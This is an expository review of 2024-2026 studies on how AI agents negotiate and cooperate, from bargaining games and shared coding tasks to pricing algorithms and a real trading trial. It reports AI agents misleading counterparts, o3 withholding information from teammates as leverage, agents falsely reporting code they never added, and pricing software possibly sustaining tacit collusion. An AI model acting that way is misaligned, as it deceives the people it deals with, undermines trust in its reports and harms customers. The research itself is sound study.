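A model's developer mainly affected how buyer and seller split the surplus. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the leading models of two companies negotiated with each other, swapping the roles of buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The stated costs of delay affected the split far more than capability did, so a customer's instructions could matter more than upgrading to a better model.

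### People playing the same game

The supply-chain experiment compares models with an ideal that people don't reach either. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare models with people directly in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They recruited 216 Americans to trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave groups of AI agents the same starting positions.

Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If player A values blue chips at 20 cents and player B values them at 90 cents, A can give B a blue chip for a green one, which earns A 30 cents and B 40 cents. The players cannot talk. They take turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two accept or refuse. The human players could take home what they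 gained in one of their two games.

Qian and colleagues tested two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a purpose-built Bayesian program. The program updates its estimates of the other players' values based on which trades they accept or refuse. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any trade that leaves it better off. Every group contained only one kind of player.

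| Players | Share of the possible surplus, across versions of the game |
|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and their proposals were refused more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often offered several chips for one and sometimes proposed trades that would have lost it money, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Because it traded away chips so readily, it sometimes had too few left for a better offer later.

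The Bayesian programs asked for a lot and were often refused, but still created the most value. It probably helped that they accepted any gain, however small. A person might have refused a greedy offer on principle, and both sides would have lost the trade.

This is good evidence that some language models from 2024 bargained about as well as people, and that others bargained worse. A fairly simple program beat both the people and the language models, which counts against any general claim that AI systems can do no better than humans. But the program's designers knew the exact rules and wrote it for this one game. The language models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although the researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and neither could reliably propose valid trades.

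### How often people fail to agree

The chip game does not give a human rate of failed negotiations, because a player who refuses one trade can accept the next. The human rejection rate in the ultimatum game is not comparable with the failure rate in Liang and Xu's negotiations between copies of the same model, because a responder in the ultimatum game gets a single offer and Liang and Xu's agents had ten rounds to agree. People reject 16% of ultimatum offers, and 1.1% of the negotiations between copies ended without a deal.

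Experiments on supply contracts allow a closer comparison. Liang and Xu cite Davis and Hyndman (2021), who found that people bargaining under private information also agreed at high rates and with little delay. They also cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found language models more inclined to agree than people, which created more value but may have divided it less equally. So there is no sign that language models reach agreement less often than people do in simple trade between two parties.

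Records of people haggling on a marketplace such as eBay would show how often negotiations end without a sale, but not how often a deal could have helped both sides. A buyer who walks away may value the item at less than the seller's lowest price. Buyers and sellers can also look for someone else to trade with. In most experiments with language models, a deal that would benefit both sides always exists, and the agents have no one else to trade with. A model that agrees 99% of the time under those conditions has not necessarily negotiated better than a person who agrees half the time on a marketplace.

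### Talking without keeping to a plan

Models do less well when they have to fit their plans together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents buy materials from a shared supply. Each has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. Each pair plays four rounds.

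The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflicted. If each agent could earn 100 points with the whole supply to itself, the two together could earn at most about 200 points in some scenarios, 160 in others and 100 in the rest. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games. The agents' combined orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds.

Three other conditions help to explain why pairs fell short of the best joint result.

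| Condition | What the researchers changed | What happened | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | One model planned for both sides with all the information | Every model solved every scenario | The models cannot work out the best plan |
| No talk | The agents ordered without exchanging messages | Under strong conflict, pairs earned 18% of the best joint reward, compared with 63% when they could talk | The messages are useless |
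| Full transparency | Each agent saw the other's projects before talking | One pair of models rose from 80% to 85% of the best joint reward | Hidden projects cause most of the loss |

The models succeeded in the oracle condition by design, since the researchers kept only the scenarios that every model had solved alone on its first attempt. An agent that plans for both sides also doesn't have to predict anyone's order. But the condition shows that the models could do the arithmetic.

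Ordinary selfishness could explain some of the losses under strong conflict. But even when the agents' interests were fully compatible and neither had to give anything up, pairs that could talk earned only 87% of the best joint reward and found the best plan in about 70% of rounds. Without messages, pairs earned 57% and found the best plan in 40% of rounds.

The researchers ran the transparency condition with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 120 games. It had mixed effects:

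- The pair exceeded the supply in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%.
- Equal splits that left both short of the best plan fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%.
- The pair found the best plan in 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% before, so it did no better by this measure.
- When the pair had settled for a mediocre plan that stayed within the supply, it repeated the plan unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

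Knowing each other's projects helped the agents avoid disasters, but it also led them to settle on a plan early and keep it even when a better one was available. They still broke agreements about as often as before, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8%. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out its order from scratch, without mentioning the proposal in its private reasoning. In others, it went back to the order that earned it the most. Another language model identified these broken agreements and agreed only moderately well with human readers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

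The agents also rarely took turns. When a scenario favours one side, two agents can share the gains by alternating who gets the larger reward. The larger reward switched sides from one round to the next 16.3% of the time, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

Hidden information seems to explain only part of this shortfall. Before the agents could see each other's projects, the pair in the transparency condition missed about 20% of the best joint reward. Seeing the projects recovered a little over a quarter of that loss, though each agent still did not know how many points the other's projects were worth. In a small test of 12 games that revealed the points too, pairs found the best plan in 64.6% of rounds, compared with 50.0% when they saw only the projects.

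The theory of private information describes losses that even perfect reasoners cannot avoid, but these agents lost a good deal more, in ways the theory does not cover. A related explanation, that nobody can enforce promises, might account for an agent that takes more than it agreed to. But an agent that exceeds the supply gets nothing, so many of these broken agreements look like mistakes, and better models may make fewer of them. People also forget what they agreed and stick with their first idea, and the experiment did not include pairs of people, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than people would.

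The study also tested whether AI systems with different training cooperate less well. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Almost all of the difference arose because the mixed pair's orders exceeded the supply less often. In rounds where orders stayed within the supply, all three pairs earned about 90%. Two copies may be more likely to order the same scarce material because they reason alike.

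When interests were compatible, pairs of Qwen and a stronger model did better than two copies of Qwen but worse than two copies of the stronger model. In these cases, the partner's ability mattered more than whether the two models were the same. This is one of the few direct comparisons of mixed and matched pairs, and it does not support the claim that different training makes negotiation fail.

### Knowing what the other side wants

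Even an agent that knows what its partner wants may not use that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. A skilled negotiator would give way on terms that matter more to the other side and ask for something in return. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither.

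The table shows average scores for completed deals, where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the extra information, it did worse and the buyer did better. The seller had understood the list. Halfway through the talks, informed agents generally identified the other side's main priorities correctly in their private reasoning more than 70% of the time. But the seller used this knowledge to please the buyer and asked for little in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got a price within about $1,000 of what they got when the buyer gave way. The final price depended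 much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Information made the deals somewhat more efficient, raising the combined score from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were. The theory correctly predicted that openness increases the total gain, but not who would benefit. A company that keeps its agent's priorities secret to avoid exploitation would have had little to fear from this seller, though that could change as models become better negotiators.

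Nearly all of the failures, at rates of 12% to 22%, were bargaining failures, because each side's walk-away point was the worst contract it could sign and almost any permitted deal would have been better for both. But these rates are not very stable. When Cosentino and colleagues ran another 100 talks in which neither side was informed, only 5% failed.

They also tried making the agents more strategic by having them name one term to concede and one to demand in return before each offer. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. Each offer looked sensible on its own, but the two agents' packages were incompatible.

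In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a similar reversal with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Copies of the same model haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds, with both sides sending a message and a price in each round. Once the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. They reached a deal in at least 97.5% of talks.

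When one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own, the less informed agent got most of the surplus. Its share was 58% to 70% as the buyer and 62% to 68% as the seller. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, since the informed agent can offer just enough to make a deal worthwhile for the other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the less informed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed one gradually moved towards it.

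Another language model scored the informed agents' honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, which means they typically misled the other side without quite lying. Their dishonesty gained them little and prevented very few deals.

That does not refute the theory of private information, because there was always a price both sides could accept. For a kilogram of rice, $2.10 was always acceptable, since the seller's minimum was never above it and the buyer's maximum was never below it.

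### Trust without agreement

Talks with more parties fail far more often, at least when one party wants them to fail. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues and four options for each. One agent secretly wanted no agreement, but a deal needed only four votes, and every game had a deal that was better for all four honest agents than walking away.

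In the main setting, with step-by-step reasoning, groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 47% of games and groups using Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. Without such reasoning, Grok agreed in 66.5% of games, but this may not reflect better cooperation, because its invalid-agreement rate was 45.9%. An agreement is invalid when an agent accepts less than it would have got by walking away. The reasoning version of Grok made no invalid agreements. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5% of games, with an invalid-agreement rate of 67.8%.

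Sarker and colleagues then let the agents rate each other's trustworthiness after every game and carry the ratings into the next. By the fifth game, honest agents rated the saboteur below everyone else in at least 82.5% of assessments, but the ratings did not significantly increase agreement.

In a setting with fewer hard bargainers, Grok agents that were told how to use their ratings reached agreement 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points more often than Grok agents that had the same ratings but no instructions. When the ratings were random, agents with the instructions did not agree significantly more often than agents with no ratings at all, so the agents needed accurate ratings as well as instructions. Gemini formed the most accurate ratings, but the instructions did not significantly change its agreement rate.

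The agents' reasoning shows how they failed to use what they knew. In some games, an honest agent trusted the proposer but rejected an acceptable deal because it hoped for a better one. In others, an agent correctly expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail anyway, although it could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

These failure rates do not apply to ordinary negotiations, because the main setting included a saboteur and two of the four honest agents were told to hold out for more than their minimum. Five people with the same instructions might also fail often, but the study did not test people. It does show that detecting bad partners, an ability many arguments for AI cooperation rely on, is not enough to secure good deals.

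### Training agents to bargain

Most of the models in these experiments were trained as general assistants, which may explain why they gave way so easily. A company that sells negotiating agents would have reason to train them to seek profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many responses, and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

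Training only one side moved the price strongly in that side's favour. A trained buyer gained about 45% of the surplus in price, and its honesty score fell by about a third of a point. A trained seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one of the two training methods, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the untrained buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money. Those deals count towards the agreement rate even though the buyer should have walked away.

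They then trained a single model to play both roles by bargaining with itself. Prices mostly rose in the seller's favour and fewer talks succeeded, although a model that played both sides and earned nothing when talks failed might be expected to learn an even split. When only one side knew both limits, the total surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points. Every completed deal in this game creates the full surplus, so this drop means up to 14 more failures in every 100 talks. The trained model's messages remained polite and bland even as its offers went beyond what the other side could accept.

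This is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison between two companies' models, because it compares the same model before and after. It supports the suspicion that AI systems which learn by competing for rewards will cooperate less well than today's assistants. But the researchers trained only one small model, turned off its step-by-step reasoning and used ten cheap goods. They also didn't compare the model with people, so the trained model may still have failed less often than people would.

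Training can also raise agreement rates. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to choose the better of two negotiations and used their answers to build a score for buyers. The score combines how much the buyer saved, how far it moved the price, and how closely its purchase matched what it wanted. Feedback based on this score raised the agreement rates of several older models, whether the researchers put it in the prompt or used it for training. *Used Car Salesbots?* found the opposite, but its models and tasks differ too much from these to show that the choice of reward caused the difference. Buyers may also have closed more deals by paying more, so the higher agreement rates do not show that both sides gained.

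## AI agents working towards a shared goal

When a buyer and a seller fail to reach a deal, the cause may be a conflict of interest, since they want different prices. A team with one common goal has no such conflict, so if it does badly, its members must be either unwilling to help each other or unable to work together well.

Someone who never sends a colleague a requested file may want to keep it to herself, or may have missed the request. The team suffers just as much either way, but a bonus for sharing would help only in the first case, and a better way to track requests only in the second. The difference also matters for predictions about AI, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes but will not necessarily be more willing to help.

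### Sharing information at no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested how well AI agents work towards a shared goal. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each started with a different part of a pool of 100 pieces of information, such as the sales figures for one quarter. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public list showed which agents held each piece. In every round, an agent could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

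Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others. Each finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have had no reason either to share information or to withhold it. Only an agent that wanted to earn more than the others, like the spiteful agents Clifton describes, would have gained by withholding it.

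The best plan is for each agent to request every piece it needs, send every piece it is asked for and submit each task as soon as it can. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this plan finished 204 on average, which Yadav and colleagues used as the standard for perfect play.

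To separate unwillingness from inability, they also ran two versions in which the system did part of the work. In one, the system sent all the requests, and the agents had to decide whether to help. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The percentages below are relative to perfect play.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automatic | Help automatic |
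|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the system supplied the help, but very badly when its copies had to help each other. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, mostly helped when asked, but often failed to ask for what they needed or to submit their work.

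Even moderate withholding can greatly reduce the number of tasks agents finish in this game. In the ordinary version, o3 answered about 60% of requests truthfully. If a task depends on four requests and each has a 60% chance of success, all four succeed only 13% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect because agents could ask again, but it helps explain why they finish so few tasks despite answering most requests.

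There is only weak evidence that more capable models cooperate less, as the title suggests they might. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The correlation between these scores and performance in the game was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. The contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini is striking, but one pair of models is little evidence of a general pattern.

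### Unwilling or unable?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose to withhold information. The case for this is good for o3 but much weaker for the other two.

GPT-5-mini and o3-mini did far worse when the system made requests for them than when they had to make their own, which should not happen if their only obstacle is unwillingness to help. The automatic requests may have given the agents more messages than they could handle. Withholding information from others also doesn't explain why o3, with automatic requests, submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it held all the information, compared with 100% when help was automatic.

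The "private thoughts" that each agent had to record every round provide further evidence. The researchers searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agents were all on the same side.

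The search was crude, since it counted any use of the word "leverage", and stated reasons can be misleading. But o3 also used words about trade and negotiation about 30 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it seems to have treated teamwork as a series of deals. GPT-5-mini talked about withholding or leverage less often, in 8.1% of its entries. The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%, even though its agents finished only about 27 tasks per run in the games searched, so they were probably confused or overloaded rather than unwilling.

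Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the game:

- **Explicit instructions** told the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately.
- **A payment** gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- **Limited visibility** hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts.

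| Model | Ordinary game | Explicit instructions | Payment | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 68.5% | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 81.6% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 76.9% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% | 20.6% |
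| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 12.4% |

The payment nearly tripled o3's output and helped it much more than the instructions did, as we would expect from an agent that understood the game but saw no benefit in giving information away. GPT-5-mini gained more from the instructions, which doubled its output without any payment. It may not have worked out that maximising everyone's revenue meant answering every request at once.

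Hiding information helped several models. The ordinary game showed every agent a list of what each of the others had earned, which could make a shared task look like a contest. But the researchers removed three things at once, so removing the list may not have caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with less information, though its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

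Larger teams had more trouble. With 20 agents instead of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell to 73% of perfect play, and DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with 10.

Yadav and colleagues did not test human teams, so their study shows that some models cooperate poorly but doesn't show that they cooperate worse than people. If each agent started with ten pieces and asked for everything it lacked, an agent would receive about seven requests in the first round. People could handle that many requests, but they might also hoard information if they saw a list of who was earning the most. The study also had no mixed teams, so it doesn't show whether nine helpful agents would have changed how an o3 agent behaved.

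### Two agents writing one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more realistic work. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features to existing software. In one example, one agent has to make images stay editable after they are saved, while the other has to make the software back up the old file before overwriting it. Both features change the same saving function, but experts had checked that they could work together.

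Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. The two agents could message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran tests on both features. The pair succeeded only if all the tests passed. For comparison, the researchers also had a single agent work on both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
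| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of the two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of one agent working alone. On 46 apparently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, and the larger teams did worse than that.

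Messaging did not help the pairs succeed. Removing the messaging tool changed no model's success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points, although agents that had the tool spent up to a fifth of their actions on it. Messages did reduce the number of conflicting edits, especially when the first message contained a plan. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of those cases, compared with 51.5% when the first message had no plan.

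The agents were better at agreeing on where to edit than on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add different options to a function that sorts a list into groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers. They never settled whether "CA" and "ca" should count as the same by default, and the second agent reported the wrong setting. But their instructions told them to give exact line ranges and avoid overlapping edits, and didn't mention settings of this kind. Different instructions might have led to a more useful conversation.

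Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent announced what code it would add, and the other continued as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain it |
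| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and never got an answer |

The order of the causes is uncertain because it is based on only 50 cases. In bargaining theory, a party breaks a commitment because it gains by doing so, but an agent that failed to write the promised code gained nothing, since both agents failed if the tests did. Its partner also could not check whether it had kept the promise, because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. These failures are more like the misunderstandings that wasted value in negotiations than like o3's bargaining or the free-riding of reasoning models in the public goods game.

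Some cases are harder to classify. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a section of code because their two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so. The partner may have thought it was helping by doing all the work, though a person who did this would probably seem rude or stubborn. Its version also contained a mistake that made the tests fail.

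### Pairs of human programmers

In a later version of *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues compared AI agents with pairs of human developers working under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three out of ten. The first version, from January 2026, had no human teams, and its claim that adding people to a team usually improves productivity came from general knowledge about human teams.

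The comparison may rest on as few as ten tasks, but even then, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time if people and agents were equally likely to succeed. A more serious concern is that the people may have been better programmers, who would have solved more tasks even without cooperating better.

Khatua and colleagues partly answer this by looking at tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working in pairs. The human pairs failed one of their ten tasks for any reason, including ordinary programming mistakes. Unless those ten tasks were unusually easy to coordinate, the agents lost much more by working together than the people did.

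This is the most direct evidence that AI agents can cooperate less well than people, and it involves no conflict of interest. It covers only one kind of work, though, and the developers had probably spent years combining their code with other people's. The later version also reports that agents had trouble using version control, the software programmers use to track and merge changes. Part of the gap may therefore come from lack of practice with this tool.

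*TeamBench* (2026) suggests how people may work differently from AI agents. It divides a task into roles so that no member has all the information. In 40 sessions with human participants, teams of people put more effort than the other groups into finding out what each member was missing. People paired with AI agents often approved the agents' work quickly. These observations don't show how often each group succeeded. Teams of AI agents did better than a single agent when that agent struggled with the task, and worse when it did well.

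### Newer models and better organisation

A newer model does not close the gap by itself. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, includes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features from *CooperBench*. One agent building both features succeeded on 26 pairs, and two agents using the standard set-up succeeded on 13. Working as a pair therefore halved Opus 4.6's successes, about the same drop as in the older models.

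With the *Relic* system, two agents running the same model succeeded on 28 pairs. Neither agent was permanently in charge, so the improvement did not come from having a permanent leader. The system's own developers reported this result, and 28 is too close to the single agent's 26 to show that two agents did better than one. But the rise from 13 to 28 without a change of model suggests that much of the loss came from how the agents worked together rather than from a fixed limit on the model's abilities.

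There is disagreement about how to make AI agents cooperate better. According to Stanford HAI, the *CooperBench* researchers believe that better prompts will not be enough and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. They also suggest giving agents ways to verify each other's promises and checking more often that their code fits together. Training may still be necessary for agents that work with unfamiliar partners, because a company can impose a good system on its own agents but not on another company's.

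On a larger set of 469 *CooperBench* tasks, the *Relic* system succeeded 79.1% of the time. The best previously released systems succeeded 59.1% of the time without a leader and 74.4% with one. *Relic*'s rate is not far below the human pairs' nine out of ten, although the tasks differed and the systems may have used different models. The large human advantage in the original comparison could therefore shrink quickly for teams whose developers control every member.

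## How deployed AI systems have dealt with each other

Long before language models, companies used automated systems that respond to each other, mainly to set prices and trade in financial markets. These systems handle real money, and nobody arranged their encounters as a test. Outside the laboratory, however, cooperation between two systems can harm everyone else.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

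Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Rival petrol stations face a prisoner's dilemma, as in this made-up example of daily profits. Station A's profit comes first in each cell.

| | B charges a high price | B charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges a high price | €120, €120 | €48, €144 |
| A charges a low price | €144, €48 | €90, €90 |

If station A cuts its price and station B takes a day to notice, A earns an extra €24 that day. If B's software matches the cut within minutes, A gains almost nothing, and both soon earn €90 instead of €120. Two stations that learn this may keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

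Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether pricing software has this effect in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country. They did not know which stations used the software, so, according to a 2021 version of the paper, they looked for stations whose habits changed abruptly, for example by changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals. If at least two of these habits changed within four weeks, they assumed the station had adopted the software.

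Well-run stations might be more likely both to buy software and to earn high margins, which would distort a simple comparison of stations with and without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters would not normally base a brand-wide decision on one station's manager.

The 2021 version compares two-station markets where neither, one or both of the stations had adopted the software. Margins were no higher where one had adopted it than where neither had. Where both had, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. There was no significant change at stations without a competitor in their postcode, so better forecasts of demand probably don't explain the increase.

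Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the final results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adopting algorithmic pricing raised a station's margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it.

The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut prices immediately when a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. We would expect this pattern if the algorithms had slowly learned that undercutting is unprofitable. It does not prove collusion, because in some economic models algorithms raise prices without colluding, or make similar mistakes that keep prices high. Assad and colleagues knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anticompetitively.

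People set the prices in markets where neither station had adopted a pricing algorithm, so the study has something close to a human baseline, which is unusual for evidence from outside the laboratory. Pairs of algorithms apparently kept prices higher than pairs of people did. This counts against a general claim that AI systems cooperate less well than people, and contrasts with the finding that simple learning algorithms cooperated less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it concerns one narrow kind of cooperation, in which each side can see everything the other does and only has to leave its own price alone.

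It is also unclear whether the algorithms in a market were separate. According to a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues, the Danish company a2i advertised the same pricing software to several German brands. If two petrol stations bought it, one company's program may have been setting both prices. The researchers could not observe whether this happened.

Simulations suggest that whether AI systems cooperate could depend heavily on whether they use the same algorithm. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), pairs of simulated sellers using different algorithms rarely kept prices above the competitive level. Pairs using the same algorithm did, but only with one type of algorithm.

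A shared program can also coordinate its users by collecting information from all of them. Plaintiffs in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, claiming that it had helped landlords coordinate on higher rents. If that is true, the landlords were cooperating through a common adviser, which people can do without AI.

People also have to choose to use pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm colluded when it played itself, and prices were higher at first when participants could hand over the decision completely. But fewer people used it as they gained experience, and prices fell, so the experiment provided only limited evidence that the algorithm increased collusion.

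### The flash crash

Automated systems can also do harm without cooperating. On 6 May 2010, prices in US financial markets collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their staff's conclusions in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

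*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of the crash. The markets were already nervous when an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program tried to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers.

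These traders then began to pass contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, and under its rule, 27,000 traded contracts would justify selling about 2,400 more in the next minute. Volume was a very poor sign at that moment because the traders had added almost nothing to their holdings.

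Orders to buy these contracts soon fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. In other markets, the prices of some shares and funds kept falling. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" for that year's flash crash. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a trader in London of manipulating the same market with large orders that he intended to cancel, so some of the pressure on prices may have been deliberate. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Their programs could therefore take part in a crash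 without malfunctioning or starting to work against each other.

The flash crash was a case of too little coordination, but it is weak evidence about cooperation. The programs were not trying to reach an agreement, and anyone who bought near the bottom made money. We also don't know how human traders would have behaved that afternoon, and people caused market panics long before computers existed. The clearest difference between the programs and people is speed, since few people could have understood what was happening within 15 seconds, let alone agreed to stop. An automatic pause solved part of the problem without making any of the programs more cooperative.

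### Agents that traded for real people

Language models have only recently begun to bargain with each other over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell and at what prices, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting the employees. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

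The participants mostly considered the deals fair, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he probably would not have done himself.

Anthropic did not report how many worthwhile deals the agents missed. Most items did not sell, but perhaps nobody wanted them at a price the owner would accept.

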